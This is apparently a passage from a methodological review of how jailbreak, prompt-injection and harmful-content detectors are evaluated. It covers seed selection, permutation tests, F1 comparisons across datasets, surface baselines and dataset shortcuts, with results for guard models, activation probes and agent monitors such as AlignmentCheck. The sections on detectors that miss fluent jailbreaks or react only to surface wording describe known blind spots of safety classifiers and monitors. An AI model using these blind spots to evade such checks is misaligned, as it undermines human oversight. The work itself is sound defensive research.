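Resampling cannot fix a test set with only one group. The 500 SAA prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues took from MTK's release all contain essentially the same harmful request, so a narrow interval around MTK's recall would not show how well MTK detects other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues also built a second set with 850 different requests. On that set, MTK's recall was 0.112, 0.007, 0.999 and 0.018 on the four models, nearly the same as before, which makes the original result much more convincing.

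### One run out of fifty

Many detectors are also built using random choices. In MTK's released code, a random seed determines the reference prompts, the attacks sampled for the test, and the random steps in the algorithm that turns the comparisons into a score. The code comes with a preset seed for each model.

Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with about 50 seeds per model. By mean AUROC, the preset seed ranked second on Llama-2 and first on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The probability that seeds picked at random would rank this high on all four models is about 1 in 3 million. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, but luck is a very unlikely explanation.

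The best of 50 runs is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, so reporting it alone overstates what another user would get. MTK's mean AUROC changed fairly little from seed to seed, but recall on individual families changed much more. On Mistral, recall on SAA ranged from 0.000 to 1.000, with a median of 0.303, and the preset seed gave 1.000. Recall still covered the whole range when only the reference prompts changed.

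A bootstrap interval for one run does not include variation between training runs, because the bootstrap resamples only the test examples. To include it, Abbasi and colleagues pick one of several trained versions at random for each bootstrap sample. Shire and Kim report the mean and standard deviation over five training runs. For one of their detectors, the FPR on harmless legal text was 25.4% with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points. Judged on a single run, the same detector could have seemed fine for lawyers to use or nearly unusable.

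### Testing a result against chance

A permutation test measures how often a detector with no skill would do as well as the real one. It keeps the detector's scores, shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the examples, and recalculates the metric. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

Suppose a detector flags 12 of 20 harmful prompts and 7 of 20 harmless ones. Its J is 0.25, but about 10% of shuffles give a J at least as high, so the result is weak evidence of skill. With ten times as many prompts and the same rates, fewer than one shuffle in a million would give a J that high.

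After each shuffle of the labels, the developer must repeat everything they did after seeing the real labels. If they chose the threshold on the test set, they have to search for a new threshold on every shuffle, or the benefit of the search will look like skill. If examples come in groups with the same label, the shuffle should swap labels between whole groups.

Goehausen and Sousa also list a random-label control among their checks. In such a control, the developer shuffles the labels and retrains the detector. If the retrained detector still beats chance on held-out data, there is probably a leak between training and test data or a mistake in the evaluation.

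Random scores can serve the same purpose, and they are particularly useful for the AUPRC, whose chance level varies from run to run. Abbasi and colleagues gave random scores to their AgentDrift test sessions 2,000 times and calculated the prevalence-weighted AUPRC:

| Attack rate | Average of random scorers | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.009–0.016 |
| 2% | 0.022 | 0.019–0.027 |
| 10% | 0.102 | 0.093–0.114 |

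At a 1% attack rate, a detector with an AUPRC of 0.015 would be 50% above the prevalence but still within the range of random scores. AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 scored 0.048, well above that range. The range is much wider for smaller test sets. With one harmful example among 100, a random ranking has a 5% chance of placing it in the top five, which gives an average precision of at least 0.20, twenty times the prevalence.

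A small p-value shows only that a detector is better than chance. With tens of thousands of examples, even a difference of two percentage points between recall and FPR will pass the test easily.

### A permutation audit of five production classifiers

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) applied a permutation test to single prompts. A harmless prompt and its paraphrases mean the same thing, so when a classifier scores them all, the original should be equally likely to have any rank. Its rank gives a p-value, and over many harmless prompts these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

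The audit covered Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation model, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. Punjabi used 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of requests that look harmful but aren't. The p-values were clearly unevenly distributed for every classifier. The largest gap between their cumulative distribution and a uniform one ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across the classifiers, and every bootstrap interval for the gap excluded zero.

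Uneven p-values suggest that a classifier reacts to wording as well as meaning. But the original prompts are in these collections because they look harmful, and a paraphrase can lose the word that made them look that way, which may also explain the unevenness.

Punjabi then used the paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt, with the following results across the five classifiers:

| | Default threshold | Threshold from paraphrases |
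|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 5–92% | 11–23% |
| JailbreakBench attacks caught | 36–100% | 10–42% |

The default false-positive rates show how much five products with similar purposes can differ at the settings their developers chose. They don't estimate the rates for ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts are hard negatives. The new thresholds cut false alarms by a factor of up to 7.7, but the lowest rate rose from 5% to 11%, so at least one classifier apparently raised more false alarms than before on some of the prompts.

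The FPR is still far above 1%, and lowering it to 1% with this method would be hard. With k paraphrases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), so a 1% target would need at least 99 paraphrases of every prompt. Punjabi also proposes a version that is easier to deploy. It uses split-conformal calibration, which sets the threshold on separate data, broadly as Bista and colleagues do.

Recall fell to between 10% and 14% for four of the five classifiers, no higher than the false-positive rates of 11% to 23%. There is therefore little sign that these four do better than chance at these thresholds. The comparison is rough because the attacks and the harmless prompts come from different collections. Llama Guard 4 still caught 42% of the attacks, and Punjabi found a similar pattern for two related models, Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard.

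## Why scores from different datasets cannot be compared directly

Papers on guard models usually give each model a row of F1 values, with one column per dataset. The 4-billion-parameter model in *HaloGuard 1.0* has this row, in percent:

| OpenAI moderation | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.4 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.2 |

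The developers call SimpleSafetyTests the model's best benchmark and ToxicChat its weakest. But the datasets differ in at least six ways that affect F1, and a reader can correct for only some of them:

| What differs | Can a reader correct for it later? | What the correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Yes | Recall and false-positive rate (FPR) on each set |
| Negative mix | In part | FPR for each kind of harmless example |
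| Dataset version | Sometimes | The verdict on every example, with its ID |
| Threshold rule | Sometimes | The score of every example |
| Definition of harm | Only by relabeling | The texts and a single written policy |
| Unit judged (prompt or response) | No | A new test run |

### Prevalence and always-flag F1 in current test sets

Most of the class counts below come from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), and the WildGuardTest counts come from Chrabąszcz and colleagues. The last column gives the F1 of a hypothetical detector with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 on every dataset.

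| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | Prevalence | Always-flag F1 | F1 of the imaginary detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, full test half | about 362 | about 4,721 | 7.1% | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| ToxicChat, smaller version | 362 | 2,491 | 12.7% | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI moderation | 522 | 1,158 | 31.1% | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 754 | 945 | 44.4% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| XSTest, prompts | 200 | 250 | 44.4% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
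| BeaverTails, sample of 2,000 responses | 1,106 | 894 | 55.3% | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Aegis | 233 | 126 | 64.9% | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The imaginary detector makes about 290 correct flags and 249 false ones on the smaller ToxicChat, and 186 correct flags and 13 false ones on Aegis. Its F1 is therefore 22 points higher on Aegis, although it separates the classes equally well on both datasets. It beats always-flag by 42 points on ToxicChat but by only 8 on Aegis.

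A reader who knows recall and FPR can convert F1 to any prevalence:

F1 = 2π × recall / [π × (1 + recall) + (1 − π) × FPR]

Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting this value against prevalence instead of printing one F1 per dataset. They warn that a researcher could otherwise pick the prevalence at which their own classifier wins. (Rescaling an AUPRC by its baseline doesn't solve the problem for AUPRCs, as an earlier section showed.)

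*HaloGuard 1.0* gives recall and FPR only as averages over all datasets, so exact conversion isn't possible. The F1 and the class counts still limit how large Youden's J (recall minus FPR) can be. On Aegis, an F1 of 88.0 could mean a recall of 0.79 with no false alarms, or a recall of 1.00 with an FPR of 0.50. J is therefore between 0.50 and 0.79. The same calculation for the other sets, assuming that HaloGuard's developers used the class counts above and the smaller ToxicChat, gives:

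| Test set | F1 | Always-flag F1 | Difference | Possible J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | undefined |
| HarmBench | 99.2 | 100.0 | −0.8 | undefined |
| WildGuardTest | 96.2 | 61.5 | 34.7 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Aegis | 88.0 | 78.7 | 9.3 | 0.50–0.79 |
| OpenAI moderation | 87.4 | 47.4 | 40.0 | 0.78–0.87 |
| ToxicChat | 84.5 | 22.5 | 62.0 | 0.73–0.95 |

The model can't beat a classifier that flags everything on the benchmark where it scores highest, because every prompt in that benchmark is harmful. It beats that classifier by the widest margin on the benchmark where it scores lowest. The model actually looks weakest on Aegis, where J would be 0.66, compared with 0.82 on ToxicChat, if precision and recall were equal on each set.

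### Definitions of harm

Qwen3Guard's middle answer, "controversial", helps show how much the definition of harm matters. Strict mode counts it as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 for both modes, here for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test set | Prevalence | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 12.7% | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 31.1% | 68.8 | 81.3 |
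| WildGuardTest | 44.4% | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Aegis | 64.9% | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The Qwen team attributes the reversal to stricter labeling of borderline prompts in Aegis than in the OpenAI set. But strict mode also scores higher on the dataset with the higher prevalence of harmful prompts, and prevalence alone could produce that pattern. Flagging an extra group of prompts raises F1 if the harmful share of the group is more than half the current F1. Suppose the "controversial" label were equally common among harmful and harmless prompts, so that the harmful share of the group equaled the prevalence. Strict mode would then raise F1 on Aegis, where prevalence is 65% and the threshold is 38%, and lower it on the OpenAI set, where prevalence is 31% and the threshold is 41%.

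The changes are too large for prevalence alone to explain. Given the class counts, the F1 values imply that a "controversial" answer has a likelihood ratio of at least 1.1 on Aegis and at most 0.77 on the OpenAI set. The same answer is therefore evidence of harm on Aegis but evidence against it on the OpenAI set. Different labeling policies or different kinds of prompts would explain this, and adjusting for prevalence would not remove either difference.

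Researchers using the same dataset can also define harm differently. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each prompt one label for toxicity and another for jailbreaking, and marks 7.18% of prompts as toxic and 1.78% as jailbreaks. *Granite Guardian* (2024) counts a prompt as harmful if either label is positive, so its harmful class can be larger than in a paper that uses only the toxicity label.

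Relabeling is possible, but someone must decide whose policy to use. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their model's apparent errors against their own written policy and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. They overturned the benchmark's label for 77% of the apparent misses, such as "Write a plan for world domination", but for only 3% of the apparent false alarms. This lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. They call the corrected figures a conservative lower bound on performance, but this is hard to accept because they reviewed only the cases where the model disagreed with the benchmark. Corrections could therefore only improve the model's score, and prompts that both the model and the benchmark got wrong still counted as successes.

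Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark instead keeps each source's own definition of "harmful", which means an immoral action in one of its seven datasets and a toxic statement about a group in another. The benchmark converts each source's labels to "flag" or "do not flag". Two language models relabeled 150 items under the source policies, and their labels mostly matched the converted ones (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.89 and 0.87). This supports the conversion, but the seven definitions are still not equivalent.

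### Harmless examples that look harmful

The same classifier can have very different false-positive rates on the hard negatives in XSTest and OR-Bench. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a software library for guard models called any-guardrail, ran two models on both sets. According to its *WildGuard* page, WildGuard flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 78.9% of those in OR-Bench. The corresponding rates for PolyGuard were 1.6% and 73.3%, according to the *PolyGuard* page.

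WildGuard's training data may explain part of the gap. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, describes harmless training prompts based on XSTest's ten categories of misleading requests. A low FPR on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles other hard negatives. A reader can correct for the mix of harmless prompts by weighting the FPR of each kind, as in the AgentDrift example, but not if a paper gives only F1.

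### Several datasets under one name

Lin and colleagues collected 10,166 prompts and used half for testing. To save work, they treated prompts that Google's Perspective API scored very low as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial on 720 prompts, this method missed 1 of 48 toxic ones. Many papers test only on a version with 2,853 prompts, which *ExpGuard* (2026) still uses. That is close to half the number of prompts that humans annotated (5,634).

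The full test half has about 2,230 more prompts than the smaller version, nearly all harmless and probably easy. If a detector flags none of them, its F1 is the same on both versions, because F1 ignores true negatives. But the F1 from flagging every prompt drops from 22.5 on the smaller version to 13.3 on the full test half. Lin and colleagues measured an F1 of 20.6 for OpenAI's moderation service on the full test half, which beats flagging everything, but the same score would fall below that baseline on the smaller version. HateBERT's F1 was 11.6, and its precision of 6.3% was lower than the prevalence, so it did worse than chance.

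Other names are just as ambiguous:

- BeaverTails has 3,021 test pairs in *ExpGuard*, 33,400 pairs in *PAM* (2025) and 2,000 responses in the table above.
- *PAM* uses 813 of the 1,964 test samples in Aegis 2.0, because it needs a response with each prompt.
- ToxiChat, one of the datasets in Safety-Flag, appears to be a different dataset from ToxicChat. Hu describes it as dialogues labeled for offensiveness, with information about each speaker's stance.

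If researchers publish a classifier's verdict on every example, a reader can recalculate scores using only the examples that two versions of a dataset share. Otherwise, the reader cannot tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the difference between the versions.

### Prompts and responses

A harmful prompt can get a harmless response, so the same conversation can belong to different classes depending on whether the classifier labels the prompt or the response. On WildGuardTest, the WildGuard model has an F1 of 88.9 for prompts and 75.4 for responses. The lower score for responses may come partly from a different prevalence of harmful examples and partly from a harder task. No formula can convert one score into the other, because they measure performance on different tasks.

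On HarmBench, WildGuard's F1 is 98.9 for the prompts, which are all harmful, and 86.3 for the responses, which are not.

A printing error can also change the baseline. *WildGuard* lists 368 of the 446 responses in its version of XSTest as harmful and 78 as benign. The two counts are probably swapped, because only 271 of the 449 responses in the closely related refusal-detection set comply with the request, which makes 368 harmful responses very unlikely. Flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.90 with the printed counts and 0.30 if they are swapped. WildGuard's F1 of 0.947 is slightly above the first baseline and far above the second.

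### Threshold rules

The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model on English prompts, using whichever mode scores higher on each dataset. Strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode alone averages 86.3. Choosing the mode separately for each dataset therefore adds almost 4 points that a user who keeps the model in one mode would not get.

*HaloGuard 1.0* lists only Qwen3Guard's strict scores. The paper's smaller model averages 90.9, which is 3.9 points above the best competitor in that comparison. Its lead would be 0.9 points over Qwen3Guard's published average of 90.0. The strict-only comparison is fairer in one respect, since it uses one setting throughout, but a reader who takes averages from two papers could easily misjudge how close the models are.

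Fatehkia and colleagues make this easier to check for their own filter by reporting F1 at a fixed threshold in the middle of the scale as well as at tuned thresholds. A reader would need the score of every example to make a full correction.

### Averaging F1 across datasets

Flach and Kull consider any arithmetic average of F1 scores unsound, even over several parts of one dataset. F1 depends on the number of errors per true positive:

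(FP + FN) / TP = 2 × (1/F1 − 1)

Raising F1 from 0.40 to 0.45 removes 0.56 errors per true positive, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 removes only 0.12. Both improvements increase an arithmetic average of F1 scores by the same amount.

They propose a rescaled score that can be averaged:

F-Gain = (F1 − π) / [(1 − π) × F1]

A perfect detector gets an F-Gain of 1 and the always-flag classifier gets 0.5 at any prevalence. HaloGuard's F-Gain is 0.97 on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, 0.94 on the OpenAI set and 0.75 on Aegis. But F-Gain still depends on prevalence. The imaginary detector from the prevalence table would get 0.92 on the smaller ToxicChat and 0.71 on Aegis, so some of HaloGuard's low value on Aegis is due to the dataset. F-Gain is undefined on a set with only harmful prompts.

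An average score can also favor a detector that over-flags, depending on which datasets it includes. Here are two imaginary detectors, each with a recall and FPR that stay the same across datasets. Their scores are averaged over two groups of datasets. The first group is HaloGuard's seven datasets except Aegis 2.0, and the second is WildGuardTest, the full test half of ToxicChat, and XSTest.

| Detector | Recall | FPR | Average F1, six sets | Average F1, three sets |
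|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.10 | 81.8 | 72.6 |
| Flags more | 0.98 | 0.30 | 82.5 | 66.6 |
| Always flag | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.4 | 45.4 |

The second detector raises three times as many false alarms as the first but scores higher across the six datasets. Two of those datasets contain no harmless prompts, so false alarms cannot occur on them, and on Aegis false alarms lower the score only slightly. Across the three datasets, the first detector wins easily because ToxicChat contains so many harmless prompts.

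Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a current comparison, uses those three sets and leads with the average F1. There is a reasonable case for this average. Every model classified the same 7,232 prompts, so a difference between two models can't come from different prevalence or labels. Weighting the sets equally keeps ToxicChat, which has 70% of the prompts, from dominating. The article also publishes the instructions for each model and shows recall and specificity separately. A buyer who wants a shortlist may find a single number useful, as long as they check those two rates before choosing. The average is much less useful for judging how good a model is in absolute terms, since a classifier that flags every prompt would already get about 45.

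Standard test suites also make comparison easier. *GuardBench* (2024) combined 40 datasets with software that runs the same evaluation on every model, because results from different publications were hard to compare.

HiveTrace bases its dataset scores on recall and FPR instead of F1. It combines the scores of related datasets with a harmonic mean, then takes the geometric mean of the group scores. Both means give more weight to low scores than an ordinary average does, so a model can't make up for a failure on one dataset with a near-perfect score on an easy one. Hu fixes prevalence before the test by using equal class sizes, but this doesn't make the harmless items equally difficult across datasets. General-purpose models with fairly balanced errors still raised more false alarms on XSTest than on ToxiChat.

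### Mozilla's comparison rule

Mozilla.ai's registry of guard-model results avoids averages altogether. As *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains, each score carries a record of how someone obtained it. The software puts two scores in the same ranking only if all of these match:

- the dataset and its revision
- the label mapping, meaning which labels count as positive
- the metric
- the threshold policy, such as a fixed cutoff of 0.5 or the cutoff with the highest F1
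- the harness, meaning the software that runs the model and turns its output into a verdict

Under this rule, the registry ranks results from two releases of ToxicChat, 1123 and 0124, separately. It also keeps AUCs out of columns of F1 scores and shows a missing result as a dash instead of a zero. Since the dataset must match, the registry never ranks a model's result on Aegis against its result on ToxicChat.

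WildGuard's scores show why the harness is on the list. These are F1 values for the same model under the same dataset names:

| Dataset | *WildGuard* paper | Mozilla.ai's registry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 72.1 | 81.6 |
| Aegis | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| WildGuard's own data | 88.9 | 95.6 |

The registry doesn't explain the differences. They could come from the harness, from different samples of the data, or both. Small choices in a harness can affect the scores. For example, Mozilla.ai's software treats a prompt as harmful if the software can't read WildGuard's output for it, while another harness might drop the prompt.

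The rule depends on complete records, but every result on the WildGuard and PolyGuard pages lists the dataset revision as "unspecified". Two such scores count as a match, although a reader can't tell which version of the data either one used. The registry also marks results from models trained on the benchmark, as WildGuard was on its own data, but the rule doesn't require these marks to match. WildGuard's 95.6 can therefore appear in the same ranking as the score of a model that wasn't trained on the dataset.

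## Simple baselines that show a detector has learned the dataset

A detector can beat always-flag, have a high AUROC and pass a permutation test, yet have learned only how researchers assembled the dataset. Those checks show that its scores correlate with the labels, but not why. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset come from jailbreak collections and all the harmless ones from office email, a detector that only recognizes email will separate the classes almost perfectly, but it will also let a harmful email through.

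Many real collections have this structure. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After Fomin merged two related datasets, six of the remaining 17 had only malicious prompts and five had only harmless ones. By the published counts, a program given only the name of each prompt's dataset could use that dataset's malicious share as the score and get an AUROC of about 0.97 on the whole benchmark.

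### Running surface baselines

A surface baseline is a simple classifier that sees only cues such as word counts or length. A developer can run several of them cheaply, using the same training and test examples as the detector:

| Baseline | How to build it | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Logistic regression or naive Bayes on the frequencies of words and word pairs | Vocabulary or templates separate the classes |
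| Fixed strings | Flag any text that contains one of a few phrases from the training data | The attacks come from a few templates |
| Length | Use the number of characters or steps as the score | The classes differ in length |
| Perplexity | Use a language model's perplexity as the score | One class contains gibberish or a different kind of prose |

An AUROC far below 0.5 for length or perplexity is as much evidence of a cue as one far above it. The results by attack family showed that a perplexity filter misses most fluent jailbreaks, so a low score from that baseline alone is little reassurance.

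*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a word-frequency model with up to 20,000 words and word pairs as a lower bound on what wording alone can reveal. It also helps to read such a model's largest weights, which show the words it relies on most. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), the weights of a word-frequency model meant to recognize successful jailbreaks from the output reflected tutorial style more than harmful content.

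If a surface baseline does nearly as well as the detector, the test cannot show that the detector has learned anything deeper. The detector may still use different cues, since two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. A low baseline score is also inconclusive, because the baseline may have used the wrong features. AgentDrift used a logistic regression on surface features to check that such cues were not enough to solve its benchmark. But Abbasi and colleagues later solved it almost perfectly with a word-frequency model that used up to 50,000 words and word pairs.

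The next step is to test the detector on a dataset that played no part in its training. A low score there could mean that the detector learned the first dataset's quirks, or that its features are too weak for the second dataset. To tell these apart, the developer trains the same kind of model within the second dataset and tests it on held-out examples:

| On the new dataset | Control does well | Control does badly |
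|---|---|---|
| Detector does well | What it learned carries over | Suspect the control, for example too little training data |
| Detector does badly | What it learned does not carry over | The features may be too weak, or the labels too noisy |

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues ran both steps on their detectors of hijacked agents. For the control, they trained on four fifths of the AgentDojo sessions and tested on the rest, keeping all sessions with the same user task together. The values are AUROCs:

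| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step summaries | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequency | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

In the control, a word-frequency model trained on AgentDojo scores 0.996, so AgentDojo wasn't too hard for that kind of model. The behavior-only model scores poorly even in the control, so Abbasi and colleagues don't count its result as a clear failure of transfer.

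More tests within the AgentDrift dataset would not have exposed the problem. *AgentDrift* (2026) warns that the invented users and companies in the sessions correlate with the label in four of the five domains, and calls this the most important regularity to control for. Abbasi and colleagues made new splits in which training and test sessions shared no users or companies, and found no clear drop in AUROC for any detector. When they held out a whole domain, such as banking, the word-frequency model still scored between 0.980 and 0.996. Removing all digits, which deletes the telltale "2026", changed its AUROC by at most 0.001. One language model had written every session, following a different set of instructions for each category, and the resulting templates left traces in many words.

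AgentDojo has a simpler cue, five fixed attack strings that occur in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones. A rule that flags any session with one of these strings has an AUROC of (1 + 0.996 − 0)/2, or 0.998, without any machine learning. But the strings also occur in 94.7% of the sessions in which the attack failed. If those 4,987 sessions counted as negatives, the rule's AUROC would fall to about 0.56, because it detects attempted attacks whether or not the agent obeyed.

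Abbasi and colleagues did not train the monitor AlignmentCheck on either benchmark, yet it had an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding the failed attacks as negatives lowered these scores only slightly, to 0.916 and 0.918. The monitor may transfer because it judges the agent's actions instead of reading the tool outputs that contain the attack strings, although this experiment isn't enough to confirm that. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo. Despite the high AUROC, the monitor's built-in rule flagged 17.3% of benign AgentDojo sessions with Llama 3.3, which implies a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate.

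The experiment does not show which difference between the benchmarks made the trained detectors fail. AgentDrift is synthetic, while AgentDojo consists of real runs. The two also define a successful attack differently, and only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

With more than two datasets, a developer can leave out each one in turn, train on the others and test on the one left out. Fomin compared this with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets and holds out a random fifth of the examples. The detectors were logistic regressions that read a language model's internal activations:

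| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap reported, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Published figures for this inflation differ. The abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* on the ICLR conference website gives 8.4 points, which is the result for Llama-3.1-8B alone. The latest version of the paper gives a range of 8.0 to 16.5 points over four models, and Abbasi and colleagues cite that range. The upper end is probably slightly too low, since the printed AUROCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points.

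Six of the datasets have official test sets, which show how uneven the inflation is. These are accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Dataset | Malicious | Dataset in training | Dataset left out | Best trivial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 100 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 50 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 60 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 100 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 70 |
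| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 63 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little. Results for a left-out dataset also depend heavily on the underlying model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of hijacking attempts hidden in tool outputs, but with Qwen-3.5-2B it caught none.

When a dataset contains only one class, a detector can easily learn to recognize the dataset instead of the attack. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations with 89.1% accuracy, and with 96.6% after a sparse autoencoder had broken the activations into simpler features. One-class datasets don't fully explain the detector's drop in accuracy, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of classes.

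Fomin also looked for the features responsible for the gap. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its weight fell by more than half or changed sign when some dataset was left out of training. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most important features for Llama were shortcuts. Deleting all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. None of seven standard remedies closed it.

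The size of the gap depends on how scores are pooled and which datasets are left out together. The pooled AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so it can fall simply because one classifier's scores run higher than another's. But some left-out datasets resemble others still in the training data, which can raise the score. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, and average accuracy on the two was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time but 44.6% when both were left out. A developer should therefore leave out related datasets together.

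### Word counts against probes

Detectors that read a model's activations, often called probes, appeal to developers because the activations might encode what a prompt means. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes use that meaning. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets. A naive Bayes model that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

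They then trained probes with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless data. These probes caught 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench, and flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless instructions in Dolly. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, which is worse than chance.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful, so their accuracy was between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill" in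 harmless contexts.

The cleaned prompts are better evidence than the naive Bayes comparison because they show that the probes respond to form even when the harm is gone. But rephrasing may have made the text more like Alpaca in ways other than the instruction pattern. The results also come from very narrow training data. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that set was left out of training, while the two probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the same model caught 15.2% and 41.7%. Fomin's training sets included HarmBench, which probably helped, but wider training data seems to make a real difference.

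### Asking a general model

A detector should beat a surface baseline. A more demanding comparison is to ask a general-purpose language model, in one short prompt, whether the text is harmful. Wang and colleagues did this with three of the models whose activations they had probed. The models were between 96.5% and 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could distinguish harmful from harmless text even though the probes had failed to do so on new data.

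Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, ran this comparison on a larger scale. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, plus more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. They asked general models to answer 0 for benign or 1 for harmful, and compared them with commercial and open-source detectors. The BELLS score is

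score = ¼ × recall on disguised harmful prompts + ¼ × recall on plain harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − FPR)

Every trivial classifier gets 0.5. These are some of the results, with rates in percent:

| System | Recall, plain | Recall, disguised | FPR | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 89.6 | 6.2 | 0.890 |
| NeMo | 86.2 | 79.5 | 18.9 | 0.820 |
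| Lakera Guard | 66.5 | 77.8 | 10.1 | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

The paper's main table appears to have the two recall columns swapped. The order here follows the paper's separate results by type of harm, in which LLM Guard catches almost no plain requests. The swap doesn't affect the scores, because both recalls have the same weight.

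LLM Guard caught 80% of the disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones, so it was apparently reacting to the disguise. The BELLS score doesn't penalize this, because its false positive rate covers only plain harmless prompts. There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4 may have ranked first partly because it did the initial labeling, though humans reviewed unclear cases. Some of the specialized products are meant to catch jailbreaks, not plain harmful questions. The tests also date from early 2025.

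*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor benchmark, tested 33 systems and included harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in those tests, for an LR+ of only 1.2. General models had a median FPR of 14.2%, against 50.4% for specialized detectors. On ordinary content moderation, however, the specialized detector Qwen3Guard matched the best general models, with 94.9% recall and no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts. On prompt injections, PIGuard, another specialized detector, caught 92.1% at an FPR of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models were prompted to look for harm, not injection, which may explain part of that gap.

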